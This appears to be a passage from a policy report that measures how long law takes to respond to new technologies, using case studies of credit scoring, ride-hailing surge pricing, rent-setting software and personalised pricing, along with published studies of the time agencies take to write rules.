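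On 7 December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Wiesbaden court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The EU judges were also worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

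The ruling came almost 46 years after the French statute and 28 years after the directive. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that the case was the court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22. The delay was partly because such disputes seldom reached the court. OQ's own case took a little over five years, and few people were probably willing to spend that long on one refused loan. National regulators and courts could have applied the older laws without waiting for the court, but the Hesse authority looked at SCHUFA's scoring and found nothing wrong.

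The ruling also did not end automated scoring in Germany. German law already allows lenders to use scores if the data are demonstrably relevant under a recognised statistical method and are not exclusively addresses. The relevance requirement resembles Regulation B's standard, which is forty years older. The German law adds the limit on addresses, which bears on the Amoco dispute. The Wiesbaden court doubted that the German provision met the GDPR's conditions, and Michalsons, a law firm, reports that the case returned to that court for a decision on the exemption. In February 2025 the EU's court ruled in an Austrian case that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how an automated credit assessment used their data.

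After the first European installation of a credit scoring system in 1977, it took about zero years for Europe to have a law on automated credit decisions, but 46 years for its highest court to apply such a law to scoring.

### Machine-learning models

A scorecard gives each answer its own points, but many newer models combine hundreds of variables, and the effect of one can depend on the others. For example, a model might give 100 points to a renter with a steady job, 100 to a homeowner with a new job, and 60 to a renter with a new job. With a cutoff of 87, only the last applicant is refused. Changing either fact would have got that applicant a loan, so it is unclear which one is the reason. A popular technique averages each fact's effect over the orders in which the facts could be added, and assigns each a loss of 20 points. But neither fact lowers the score by itself, so the explanation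 only approximates the model's behaviour.

On 26 May 2022 the CFPB released a circular concluding that lenders must give specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit, whatever technology they use, according to Orrick's *CFPB reminds creditors of ECOA adverse action notice requirements* (2022). A lender may not use a model to refuse credit if it cannot explain the refusals, and not understanding its own methods is no defence. The circular also warned that lenders relying on approximate explanations must be able to validate them, which might be impossible for the least transparent models.

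A further circular in September 2023 dealt with the regulation's sample forms. Lenders could not tick the nearest reason on the form if the model had used something else, such as a customer's shopping habits. Both circulars applied the existing duty from 1976 to software that nobody had in mind then, as supporters of general law would expect.

On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew both circulars and 65 other guidance documents (SBA Office of Advocacy, *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions*, 2025). In *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the agency did not dispute the circulars' reasoning. It objected to guidance that adds to firms' costs, said it was cutting back enforcement anyway, and described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final". The consumer advocacy group NCLC (2025) pointed out that the statutes,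 Regulation B and the official interpretations were unchanged, so a borrower could still sue over a vague refusal letter. However, borrowers no longer had a federal regulator's promise to insist on specific reasons.

### The end of the effects test

In November 2025 the CFPB proposed to remove the effects test from Regulation B itself. It published the final rule unchanged on 22 April 2026, despite some 64,500 comments. Among other changes, the regulation now states that the Act "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies", as Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026) reports. The rule also deletes the test from the official comment on scoring systems, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). It took effect on 21 July 2026, when the test had been in place for 49 years.

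In *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the CFPB reasons that the Supreme Court has allowed effects claims only under statutes whose wording refers to effects, and that this Act has no such wording. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether the Act allows these claims. The Senate report on the 1976 amendments, however, stated that courts and agencies were free to look at the effects of a lender's practices, and named the employment cases they should follow. Judges who give little weight to committee reports will probably side with the CFPB.

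The change matters more for machine learning than for older scoring methods. A model with hundreds of variables can pick up differences between racial groups without including race and without anyone intending it, so a ban only on intentional discrimination would rarely catch it. Mortgage borrowers still have some protection because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows effects claims. Colorado has tried to address discrimination by automated systems through its AI law. But federal enforcement has shrunk. Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission also stopped bringing effects claims under the discrimination laws in August 2026.

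Two lawsuits challenge the rule. Two housing and lending groups filed the first in Washington on 27 May 2026 with BLDS and SolasAI, firms that test credit models for bias and so have a commercial interest in the old rule. The plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, and Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that written arguments will run until 12 January 2027. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing group filed the second on 29 October. The rule does not change the duty to give reasons or the statistical standard for systems that use age.

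### The five dates

The complaints that led to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act were mainly about how human lenders treated women, and no scandal about scoring prompted the 1976 clause. If the practice is dated from 1958, the first specific statute took 18 years to pass and 19 to take effect. If it is dated from 1989, the statute came 13 years before the practice, and the more relevant lag is the 15 years until borrowers could see their scores.

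| Event | Date | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | 1958, the first commercial scorecards | 1989, the first general-purpose score |
| Trigger event | None | None |
| First enforcement | 1980 at the latest, the federal settlement with Amoco | None |
| First specific rule | 23 March 1976, the clause on statistically sound systems | 1977, Regulation B's detailed standard |
| First specific statute | The same clause, in force on 23 March 1977 | 4 December 2003, the Act on score disclosure, with that duty in force from December 2004 |

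## Ride-hailing fares and rent-setting software

Ride-hailing apps and rent-setting software both let one program influence the prices of many separate sellers. Ride-hailing apps show passengers a raised fare before they book, but tenants usually do not know that their landlord uses such a program. Officials first acted on ride-hailing fares two and a half years after Uber began raising them at busy times, but they took about 21 years to act on rent software.

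### How surge pricing works

A ride-hailing company such as Uber or Lyft runs an app that matches passengers with drivers, most of whom use their own cars. The company sets the fare, keeps part of it and passes the rest to the driver. When too few drivers are free in an area, the app multiplies the normal fare there, a practice Uber calls surge pricing.

Suppose a ride normally costs $20. On a wet evening, 100 people in one district want a ride at that price, but only 50 drivers are free. Each $10 increase in the fare puts off 15 passengers and brings in 10 more drivers.

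| Fare | Multiplier | People who want a ride | Drivers | People left without a ride |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 1.0 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| $30 | 1.5 | 85 | 60 | 25 |
| $40 | 2.0 | 70 | 70 | 0 |

The app charges $40. Twenty more people get a ride than at the normal fare, though all 70 pay double.

This result depends on more drivers turning up. If a blizzard keeps the extra drivers at home, there are 50 drivers at any price, and the fare that balances supply and demand is about $53. The same number of people ride as at $20, so the higher fare only changes who rides and moves money from passengers to drivers and the company. The case for capping fares is therefore much stronger in an emergency than on a wet evening. Uber's economists, who had an interest in the answer, reported that the share of requests that ended in a ride fell sharply when the surge software failed in New York for 26 minutes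 on New Year's Eve 2014.

### The service came under control before its prices

Uber, then called UberCab, began carrying passengers in San Francisco in the summer of 2010. On 20 October, about four months later, two agencies ordered it to stop running an unlicensed service: the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses limousines, and the city's transport agency, which licenses taxis. The company dropped "Cab" from its name and kept operating.

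The Commission issued rules for the whole industry on 19 September 2013, after Lyft and others had started using ordinary motorists to pick up passengers. Companies had to get a state licence, check drivers' criminal records, inspect cars and carry $1 million of insurance for each accident. Colorado's governor signed the first state statute on ride-hailing on 5 June 2014, a little under four years after Uber's launch.

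Cities had usually fixed taxi fares by the mile, so a car service with changing prices did not fit the existing rules. California and Colorado in effect made surge pricing lawful by creating a new category for ride-hailing companies without fare controls. Colorado required only that companies disclose their rates or how they calculated them, and offer passengers an estimate.

### New York's emergency cap

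Uber used surge pricing widely on New Year's Eve 2011, and some passengers paid several times the normal fare. The reaction was stronger when Uber doubled its fares after Hurricane Sandy shut New York's subway in late October 2012. After complaints, Uber went back to normal fares for a time while still paying drivers the double rate.

New York already had a law for this. Since 1979 it had prohibited "unconscionably excessive" prices for essential goods and services when something abnormal disrupts the market. On 8 July 2014 the state's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, and Uber agreed on what the phrase meant for surge fares:

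1. Take the prices that Uber charged in the 60 days before the emergency.
2. Discard the three highest, each from a different day.
3. The next highest is the most Uber may charge until the emergency ends.

If the multipliers on the four most expensive days were 4, 3.5, 3 and 2.5, the cap would be 2.5, so the $20 ride could cost at most $50, slightly less than the $53 in the blizzard example. Uber adopted the same policy for emergencies across the United States.

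The agreement came 30 months after that New Year's Eve and 20 months after Sandy. It supports the argument from general law better than most cases do, because a 1979 statute needed a formula but no amendment to cover an app. The agreement applied only in emergencies. The Washington, D.C., council put a similar formula into a ride-hailing statute that took effect in March 2015. This seems to have been the first binding cap written for surge fares.

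### Meyer v. Kalanick

On 16 December 2015 Spencer Meyer, a passenger from Connecticut, sued Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, for price-fixing under the Sherman Act. Uber says that its drivers are independent businesses. Meyer argued that, if so, thousands of competitors had agreed to charge the fares that one program set, and that Kalanick, who sometimes drove for Uber, had organised them.

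Uber could have answered Meyer's argument by treating its drivers as employees, since a company cannot conspire with its own employees over its prices, but it would then have owed them wages and benefits. Uber's defenders replied that Uber was a single service setting one price for its own product, and that drivers had joined to get customers, not to avoid competing with one another.

In March 2016 Judge Jed Rakoff let the case go ahead, writing that antitrust law need not fall behind the technology for fixing prices on a large scale. But Uber's terms of service, which Meyer had accepted when he signed up, required passengers to take disputes to a private arbitrator. Rakoff thought that the sign-up screen had not given Meyer fair notice of this requirement. An appeals court disagreed in August 2017, and the case went to arbitration.

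The arbitrator ruled for Uber in February 2020. Meyer then complained of bias, because the arbitrator had remarked that he would need bodyguards if he ruled against the company. Rakoff took this for a joke and confirmed the award that August. An arbitrator's decision sets no precedent, so after more than four and a half years the courts had still not decided whether a shared fare program amounts to price-fixing. The delay was due to a clause in a private contract that sent the question to arbitration, not to slow officials.

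### Caps in India and a pay floor in New York City

Indian states set taxi fares, and some soon began regulating app fares too. In April 2016 the southern state of Karnataka issued rules prohibiting fares above the government's maximum. That month Delhi's government threatened to seize taxis that charged surge fares, and Uber and its Indian rival Ola suspended surge fares there. National guidelines issued in November 2020 allowed fares from half to one and a half times the state's base fare, and new guidelines in July 2025 raised the ceiling to twice the base fare. On the wet evening in the example, the 2020 cap would have left 25 people without a ride and the 2025 cap would have left none. The guidelines take effect only where a state adopts them, so the national dates are a poor guide to what a passenger in a given city pays.

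New York City regulated what drivers earn. Under a 2018 city law, a rule in force from 1 February 2019 required the big apps to pay at least

$$\text{pay} = \frac{0.631 \times \text{miles} + 0.287 \times \text{minutes}}{U}$$

dollars for each trip, where *U* is the share of their working time that drivers spend with a passenger. At the start *U* was 58%, so a trip of 7.5 miles and 30 minutes paid at least $23. The floor was supposed to leave drivers $17.22 an hour after expenses. It applies whatever the passenger pays, so an app can no longer cut a fare at the driver's expense below that point.

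Dividing by *U* compensates drivers for waiting, and it means the apps owe more per trip if regulators find that drivers are waiting longer. The city wrote the rule seven years after surge pricing began, but within months Lyft, and then Uber, began locking drivers out of the app at quiet times, which kept *U* up and left those drivers earning nothing.

### The EU's Platform Work Directive

A European Union directive, which each member state must turn into national law, regulates how apps manage the people who work through them. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls the work, the worker is presumed to be an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reports that workers also gain rights to information about automated systems, to human review of significant decisions,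 and to contest decisions that affect their working conditions. The directive does not cap fares, but a driver can use it to ask how the software set their pay.

The Commission proposed the directive in December 2021, and the member states adopted it on 14 October 2024. Only Germany abstained, because its governing coalition was split, according to the blog post *Zero for 27* (Thoughts of European, 2026). Member states had until 2 December 2026 to pass national laws. A day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) reported in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps.

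Four EU countries met the deadline, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (Stawiska, 2026). The fourth appears to be Lithuania, which *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026) lists among them. France was still drafting its law. In Germany, the Bundesrat, which represents the states, had only recently asked the government for a draft bill, according to *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026).

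Uber opened in Paris, its first European city, in December 2011. Measured to the directive's adoption, the lag is just under 13 years. For drivers in the other 23 countries, the lag has reached 15 years and is still growing, because they still have no national law to rely on.

### How rent-setting software works

RealPage, a software company in Texas, sells programs that recommend a rent for each vacant flat, usually every day. The best known is YieldStar. Its successor is AI Revenue Management, and RealPage also owns Lease Rent Options (LRO), once YieldStar's main rival. According to the Justice Department's complaint, YieldStar and its successor worked roughly like this:

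1. Each landlord's computer system sends RealPage its signed leases, the rents tenants really pay, the number of vacant flats and the dates when leases end. Outsiders normally see only the advertised rent.
2. The program forecasts how many flats will fall vacant and how many people will be looking.
3. It compares the building with competitors' buildings, using their private data as well, and recommends the rent that it expects to earn most. This can mean leaving some flats empty.
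4. A manager accepts the recommendation or explains why not. Some landlords let the program accept on their behalf.

Pooled data might raise rents by helping landlords increase them together. Suppose two landlords, Elm and Oak, each let 94 of their 100 flats at $1,500 and collect $141,000 a month. If only Elm raises its rent to $1,600, it loses tenants to Oak, lets 85 flats and collects $136,000, so it would not try. If both charge $1,600, each lets 91 flats and collects $145,600. A program that advises both landlords and has their vacancy data can recommend the increase to both at once, without the managers having to speak to each other.

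RealPage replies that landlords are free to refuse its recommended rents and often do, and that the software also recommends cuts. The economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim found evidence for both sides. Buildings with the software raised rents more in good years and lowered them more in bad ones, as an efficient landlord would, but rents were also higher in areas where more landlords used it. In December 2024 the White House's economic advisers put the cost at about $70 a month for each flat priced by algorithm. That figure relies heavily on assumptions about how much of the increase came from coordination.

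The rent-setting programs YieldStar and LRO both came into use in the early 2000s. RealPage bought YieldStar in 2002 and soon hired Jeffrey Roper to develop it. Roper had managed fares at Alaska Airlines, one of the eight airlines the Justice Department sued in 1992 over fare signalling. When RealPage bought LRO in 2017, the Department reviewed the merger and allowed it.

### The poster case

Two years before that merger, prosecutors had brought a criminal case over a pricing algorithm against David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon's marketplace. Many sellers there use programs that find the lowest rival price and slightly undercut it. If two such programs start at $10, they will lower the price to $9.99, then $9.98, and so on. From September 2013 to January 2014, Topkins and other sellers agreed on prices and set their programs to maintain those prices.

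The Justice Department charged him on 6 April 2015, 19 months after the agreement began. He pleaded guilty under the Sherman Act and agreed to pay $20,000. The charge was simple because people had made the agreement and the software only carried it out. The case offered little guidance on landlords who had bought the same program without ever discussing rents.

### From exposé to settlement

The news organisation ProPublica published its investigation of RealPage on 15 October 2022, and renters filed the first class action three days later. According to *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026), others sued RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators in the following months. A federal court in Nashville took over the suits. In December 2023 the judge let the main case continue but declined to treat the arrangement as automatically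 illegal, although he would have done so for an open agreement between landlords on rents. The renters would therefore have to prove that the arrangement did more harm than good.

The attorney general of Washington, D.C., sued RealPage and 14 landlords on 1 November 2023, and Arizona's attorney general followed in February 2024. The best-known official action, the Justice Department's complaint, came on 23 August 2024. All three used antitrust law, and Arizona also alleged consumer fraud.

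RealPage reached a settlement with the Justice Department on 24 November 2025. It agreed to stop its software from using competitors' private data to recommend rents, and to train its models on private data only if the data was at least a year old. It also agreed to change features that favoured rent increases over cuts and to accept a monitor. It paid no penalty and admitted no wrongdoing. Some landlords did pay, including a Blackstone subsidiary that paid nine states $7 million, as Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States* reports.

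The renters did better, with the Nashville court approving settlements worth nearly $360 million in October 2026. Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the official settlement site, gives the period they cover as 18 October 2018 to 21 November 2025. That period starts exactly four years before the first suit, which is normally as far back as federal antitrust claims for damages can reach. Tenants get nothing for the software-set rents they paid in the previous 16 years, because the practice was discovered too late for them to claim.

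In July 2026 a federal judge held that five attorneys general could still seek fines and court orders but could not claim compensation for residents, because the renters' private settlements had already dealt with those claims (Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*). The judge in the D.C. case has cancelled the trial date of 29 March 2027, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*. More than four years after the exposé, no court had ruled after a trial on whether the software broke the law.

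### City bans and state statutes

In September 2024, San Francisco became the first city to ban landlords from setting rents with software that uses competitors' private data. Philadelphia followed within weeks, and then Minneapolis, Jersey City and others.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law on pricing algorithms on 6 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It amends the state's antitrust act and covers every industry. A "common pricing algorithm" is any method that two or more firms use and that draws on competitors' data to recommend or influence a price. Firms may not use one as part of an agreement in restraint of trade, or force anyone to adopt its recommendations. The law also lets plaintiffs get past the first stage of a case, where such suits often fail, without alleging facts that rule out independent decisions by the firms.

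New York's statute, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed ten days later, covers only rents but goes further. It prohibits landlords from setting rents on the recommendation of software that performs a "coordinating function", meaning that it collects data from several landlords and uses it to recommend rents. RealPage sued in November 2025, before the law took effect, claiming that the statute restricted free speech.

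On 29 September 2026 Judge Valerie Caproni blocked the provision while the case continues. Devlin explains in *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test* that she treated the program's recommendations as commercial speech even though software produces them. To restrict such speech, a state must show a reasonable fit between the restriction and its aim. She called the decision a "close call", and Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law* reports that she thought RealPage only "marginally" likely to win. The state has asked her to reconsider, which RealPage opposes.

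The provision was in force for about nine months. Legislators wrote it because general antitrust law seemed uncertain. So far, however, the 1890 Sherman Act has changed RealPage's product more than the statute aimed at that product has.

### Prices based on personal data

Surge pricing raises the fare for everybody in an area, while personalised pricing, also called surveillance pricing, uses a customer's personal data to set the price. Delta denies using personalised pricing. New York passed the first American statute on the practice in May 2025 as part of the state budget. Businesses that set prices this way must display the sentence "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data" in capitals. The law exempts ride-hailing apps that use a passenger's location only to calculate the fare by distance and time.

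A retailers' association sued, again on free speech grounds, and the state delayed enforcement. Judge Rakoff, who had heard *Meyer*, dismissed the suit in October 2025, and businesses had to comply from 10 November. Judges are more lenient when a law requires a firm to state a plain fact than when it restricts what the firm may do with information, so disclosure laws are likely to survive legal challenges more often than bans.

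Legislators chose bans anyway in 2026. Maryland acted first, with a law on grocery prices that also covers prices that change in real time (CBS News, *New Maryland law aims to prevent instant grocery price changes in stores*). Connecticut came next. In July New Jersey banned surveillance pricing and put a one-year moratorium on new electronic shelf labels, which let a shop change prices remotely (PYMNTS, *New Jersey Bans Surveillance Pricing and Freezes Digital Shelf Labels*, 2026). Seattle's ordinance applies to grocers with at least 20 shops and starts in September 2027 (*Personalized Pricing Scrutiny Expands as FTC Previews Activity*, a note from the law firm Wiley).

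New York's legislature passed a much wider ban in June (Campbell 2026, *NY lawmakers vote to ban ‘surveillance pricing,’ but digital price tags survive*). As of 19 November, Hochul had still not decided whether to sign it (Clark 2026, *Tish James vs. The Business Council on surveillance pricing*). The state's Business Council was campaigning against the bill, arguing that it would prevent some discounts. The attorney general's office, which helped write the bill, disputes this. Devlin thinks the rent-software ruling could be used against the bill.

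On 12 November, New York City's council voted 44 to 5 to ban surveillance pricing, with fines of up to $1,000 for each violation. Smalley (2026), in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*, reports that the council cited a whistleblower from a large ride-hailing company, who said that its app charged people more when their phone batteries were low. She adds that public evidence of the practice is limited but officials are acting anyway. The FTC's October inquiry into such pricing also covers Uber. In August the agency had proposed a policy under which existing consumer law already covers firms that use personal data to set prices without properly telling customers.

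### Lag from adoption and lag from exposure

Legal response times for surge pricing and rent-setting software are very different when measured from adoption, but fairly similar when measured from the trigger event. The trigger was Hurricane Sandy for surge pricing and ProPublica's report for rent-setting software.

| Legal event | After adoption | After the trigger event |
|---|---|---|
| New York's emergency cap on surge fares | 2 years 6 months | 1 year 8 months |
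| D.C.'s statutory cap on surge fares in force | 3 years 2 months | 2 years 4 months |
| First private suit over rent software | About 20 years | 3 days |
| D.C.'s suit against RealPage | About 21 years | 1 year |
| Justice Department's complaint | About 22 years | 1 year 10 months |
| California's algorithm law signed | About 23 years | Just under 3 years |

Almost all of the difference in legal response time comes from how long it took for anyone outside the industry to object. Passengers knew the same night that they had paid a surge fare, whereas tenants saw only their rent, not the software used to set it. Dickinson's claim that ordinary law can handle new tools holds up reasonably well for the period after the rent-setting software was exposed, but badly for the two decades before.

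Secrecy explains only part of the decades of delay. RealPage advertised its software to landlords, and the Justice Department looked at the company in 2017. When ProPublica published its article in October 2022, rents had been rising steeply for more than a year, so readers were ready to be angry. The same article might have had little effect in 2012.

In December 2012 the Wall Street Journal reported that the office-supplies chain Staples showed customers different prices on its website, apparently depending on how near they lived to a rival's shop. No American legislature passed a law on personalised pricing for more than 12 years. People call a report a trigger event only if a response follows, so measuring lags from trigger events leaves out the reports that led to nothing and makes officials look more responsive than they are.

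### The five dates

The adoption date for rent software is approximate because its makers at first sold it quietly to a few large landlords. Personalised prices began no later than the date given. The first enforcement listed for them is a case in which the retailer Target paid $5 million to settle claims by Californian prosecutors that its app changed prices depending on whether a customer was in the shop.

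| Event | Ride-hailing service | Surge pricing | Rent-setting software | Personalised prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Summer 2010 | 31 December 2011 | About 2002 | 2012 at the latest |
| Trigger event | None | Hurricane Sandy, October 2012 | 15 October 2022, ProPublica's report | No single event |
| First enforcement | 20 October 2010, California's order to stop | 8 July 2014, New York's agreement with Uber | 1 November 2023, D.C. against RealPage | 2022, the Target settlement |
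| First specific rule | 19 September 2013, California | 5 June 2014, Colorado's disclosure duty; first cap, D.C., March 2015 | September 2024, San Francisco's ban | New York's disclosure law, May 2025 |
| First specific statute | 5 June 2014, Colorado | The same texts | California's law, signed 6 October 2025, in force 1 January 2026 | The same law, enforceable from 10 November 2025 |

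## Published measurements of the delay

Few people have tried to measure how long the law takes to respond to new technology. The most careful measurements cover single stages, such as how long an agency takes to write a rule or what share of bills become law. Most measurements of the full delay, from a new technology to a law about it, come from individuals who chose their own cases and dates.

### How long an agency takes to write a rule

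GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) timed 16 American rules from the start of work to final publication. GAO randomly chose two major or otherwise significant rules issued between January 2006 and May 2008 by each of eight offices in four agencies. The rules took just over four years on average. The quickest rule, on online forums for shareholders, took eight months, and the slowest, on the labelling of prescription drugs, took nearly 14 years.

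GAO split each rule's history at the publication of the proposal. These are the averages in years, rounded, for the four rules from each agency:

| Agency | Start of work to proposal | Proposal to final rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Department of Transportation | 1.5 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 4.0 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| Food and Drug Administration | 4.4 | 2.6 | 7.0 |
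| All 16 rules | 2.6 | 1.6 | 4.3 |

About 60% of the total time passed before the public saw a proposal. The SEC was the fastest agency, perhaps partly because the White House does not review its drafts. Its Market Access Rule for high-frequency traders took about nine months from proposal to adoption, which was typical by this standard.

GAO warned that its sample does not represent all agencies or all rules. Two very slow rules account for most of the Food and Drug Administration's average, and the median for all 16 rules is 3.4 years. The starting dates are the agencies' own estimates, and staff had sometimes worked on a subject for years before the official start. The four-year average also covers only finished rules, so it leaves out proposals that agencies abandon, such as the CFTC's Regulation AT, which the agency proposed in 2015 and withdrew in 2020.

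Later studies seem to differ on whether rule-making is slow. *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights*, by the consumer group Public Citizen, uses more than 20 years of the federal government's twice-yearly agenda of planned rules. It gives an average of 2.4 years for economically significant rules overall, 3.4 years for those finished in 2015, and 3.8 years for those finished in the first part of 2016. To dispute such complaints of delay, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published a study that found a median of 13 months.

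Most of the gap between the Public Citizen and Cato figures comes from their different starting points. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) explains that Public Citizen counted from the day a rule first appeared on the agenda. The Cato figure appears to start at the published proposal. In GAO's sample, the median time from proposal to final rule was also about 12 and a half months. The two groups' figures are compatible, although the groups want opposite things from regulators.

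Public Citizen's rising trend is less certain because the group sorted rules by the year in which agencies finished them. A year in which an agency completes a very old rule therefore looks slow even if agencies worked faster than before. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had just finished a rule on silica dust after more than 19 years, according to Safety+Health's *Public Citizen*. Public Citizen and Cato agree that OSHA is exceptionally slow. Public Citizen found that OSHA's major rules took an average of 12 years, and the Cato study found about ten. Cato attributed the delay to the fierce opposition that OSHA expects from industry.

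None of these studies measured the time before an agency decided to act, which made up most of the delay in the historical cases. The Civil Aeronautics Board took 322 days to write its rules on biased airline reservation screens, but the rules came about eight years after travel agents got the reservation systems. The SEC spent nine months on the Market Access Rule, which came about 11 years after high-frequency trading became a business.

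### The share of bills that become law

Congress passes very few of its members' bills. It completed 365 of 17,823 measures (2.0%) in 2021–22 and 275 of 19,315 (1.4%) in 2023–24, according to *US Congress Legislature* by the legislation tracker LegiScan. Axios' *The 118th Congress passed the fewest bills in decades* (2024) reported that the 2023–24 Congress was the least productive since at least the 1980s. A reader's letter in The Washington Times, a weak source but one that draws on the vote-tracking site GovTrack, gives a rate of 5.8% over 26 Congresses.

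The figures for the present Congress, which ends in January 2027, are incomplete. Legis1 counted 101 new laws in that Congress's first 534 days and noted that earlier Congresses nearly doubled their totals after that point.

It would be a mistake to read 1.4% as the chance that Congress will legislate on a given subject, because several members often introduce bills on the same one. If twenty bills each had an independent 1.4% chance, the chance that at least one would pass would be

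$$1 - 0.986^{20} \approx 25\%.$$

Bills on one subject tend to fail for the same reasons, so 25% is too high, but 1.4% is too low.

Congress also puts the text of small bills inside large ones. The University of Virginia's *Is Congress Getting Anything Done?* reports that hundreds of bills passed this way in 2023–24, in addition to those counted as laws. A count of separate bills would miss several of the specific rules in the historical cases because they were passed as parts of larger laws. The ban on spoofing was a clause in the Dodd-Frank Act, the first statutory text on credit scoring was a clause in a discrimination law, and New York's disclosure law on personalised prices was part of the state budget.

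### How a law spreads across the states

When Congress does not act, states may act one by one, so the measured delay depends on which state's law the analyst uses as the end point. In September 2002, California's governor signed the first American law requiring firms to tell people about leaks of their personal data. Alabama became the last state to adopt such a law in March 2018, fifteen and a half years later.

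The typical state responded much faster. In February 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint admitted that criminals had obtained records on about 145,000 people. It first notified only Californians, because no other state required notice, and complaints from elsewhere prompted many states to pass laws. More than half of the states had a notification law by the end of 2006, about four years after California.

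The spread of breach notification laws is a useful check on the formula in Kim's paper on generative AI, which assumes that coverage grows along a symmetric curve. The rollout took 15.5 years, so the formula puts the halfway point at nearly eight years, about twice the real figure. Adoption was quick after the scandal, then slow for years. Breach notification may also be an unusually easy law to copy, because it requires firms to send letters but does not restrict their business.

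### Hacking, trading programs and driverless cars

In June 2013 an independent writer compiled informal notes on how quickly Western legislators respond to new technology, and found almost nothing to cite. Economists had mostly studied industries that were already regulated. In a 1979 study of car insurance, the time between price changes was 11 months in states that did not control prices and 21 months in states that did. These figures measure delay under existing regulation, whereas the writer was looking for the lag before legislators respond to a new technology.

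The writer therefore dated a few cases by hand:

| Technology | Starting point | Legal event | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer hacking | Telephone hacking, mid-1960s | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, 1986 | About 20 years |
| High-frequency trading | 1998, with rapid growth from 2005 | No US statute by June 2013 | At least 15 years |
| Driverless cars | A desert race for robot cars, 2005 | Nevada's statute, 2011 | 6 years |

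The notes include a forecast, which is rare in this literature. The writer expected no significant regulation of high-frequency trading for years, because of resistance in New York and London and the SEC's slowness. The writer also thought the question would probably stop mattering as the industry matured and its profits shrank.

Thirteen years later, the first half looks good for the United States, where the main attempts at registration rules failed and no statute yet covers the practice. It looks weaker for Europe. The writer dismissed Germany's new act as irrelevant, but the EU adopted similar rules 11 months after the notes, although firms did not have to comply until January 2018.

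The forecast also left out enforcement. The CFTC settled its first spoofing case in July 2013, a month after the notes, and the SEC brought its first Market Access case that October. Both agencies relied on rules from 2010 that the writer omitted or treated as minor.

The second half, a forecast of nothing "significant" for "years", was mostly wrong, though it is hard to test because neither word has a fixed meaning. The writer had good evidence that the boom was over, as estimated profits from high-frequency trading in American shares fell from $4.9 billion in 2009 to at most $1.25 billion in 2012. But high-frequency firms kept about half of American share trading, and the SEC was still trying to register more of them as dealers in 2024.

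Driverless cars do not fit the pattern. Nevada passed its 2011 law at the request of Google, which wanted to test the cars on public roads. Nobody was selling rides in them yet, so the lag is negative when measured from regular commercial use. Congress, however, could not agree on national rules. It considered two bills in 2017, and according to the Washington Examiner's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*, both failed.

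The writer concluded that political responses take about as long as political cycles, and that AI could therefore advance for five years or more without meaningful political control. Three cases, each with a different kind of starting point, are weak evidence for such a large claim.

### Aviation, telephones and nuclear power

Aviation is the usual comparison. The Wright brothers flew in December 1903, and the Air Commerce Act became law 22 years and five months later, in May 1926. The delay is usually rounded to 23 years. The Act let the Secretary of Commerce inspect aircraft, examine pilots and issue safety rules.

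However, the figure is measured from an invention. The delay is 12 years if counted from the first scheduled American passenger line, which opened in Florida in 1914 and lasted about four months. Connecticut began requiring pilots to hold a licence in 1911, so the first specific statute came before commercial passenger flights. Britain regulated flying in 1920 and the Soviet Union in 1921.

The industry wanted the American law because airline promoters believed that the public would not fly without federal safety standards. Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, lobbied Congress from 1922. William MacCracken, who helped to draft the Act, had chaired the American Bar Association's committee on aviation law since 1920 (Legal History Blog, 2022). Supporters therefore needed about four years to get the Act through Congress, even with the regulated firms on their side.

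A 2026 study of AI regulation reports delays of 55 years from the first flight to a dedicated aviation agency, 58 years from the first telephone patent to the Federal Communications Commission, and four years for nuclear power, which began as a government project. The two longer figures depend on which agency is counted as the first regulator. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 had already set up an Aeronautics Branch in the Commerce Department, and Congress gave federal railway regulators authority over telephone companies in 1910, 34 years after the patent.

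### From principles to law

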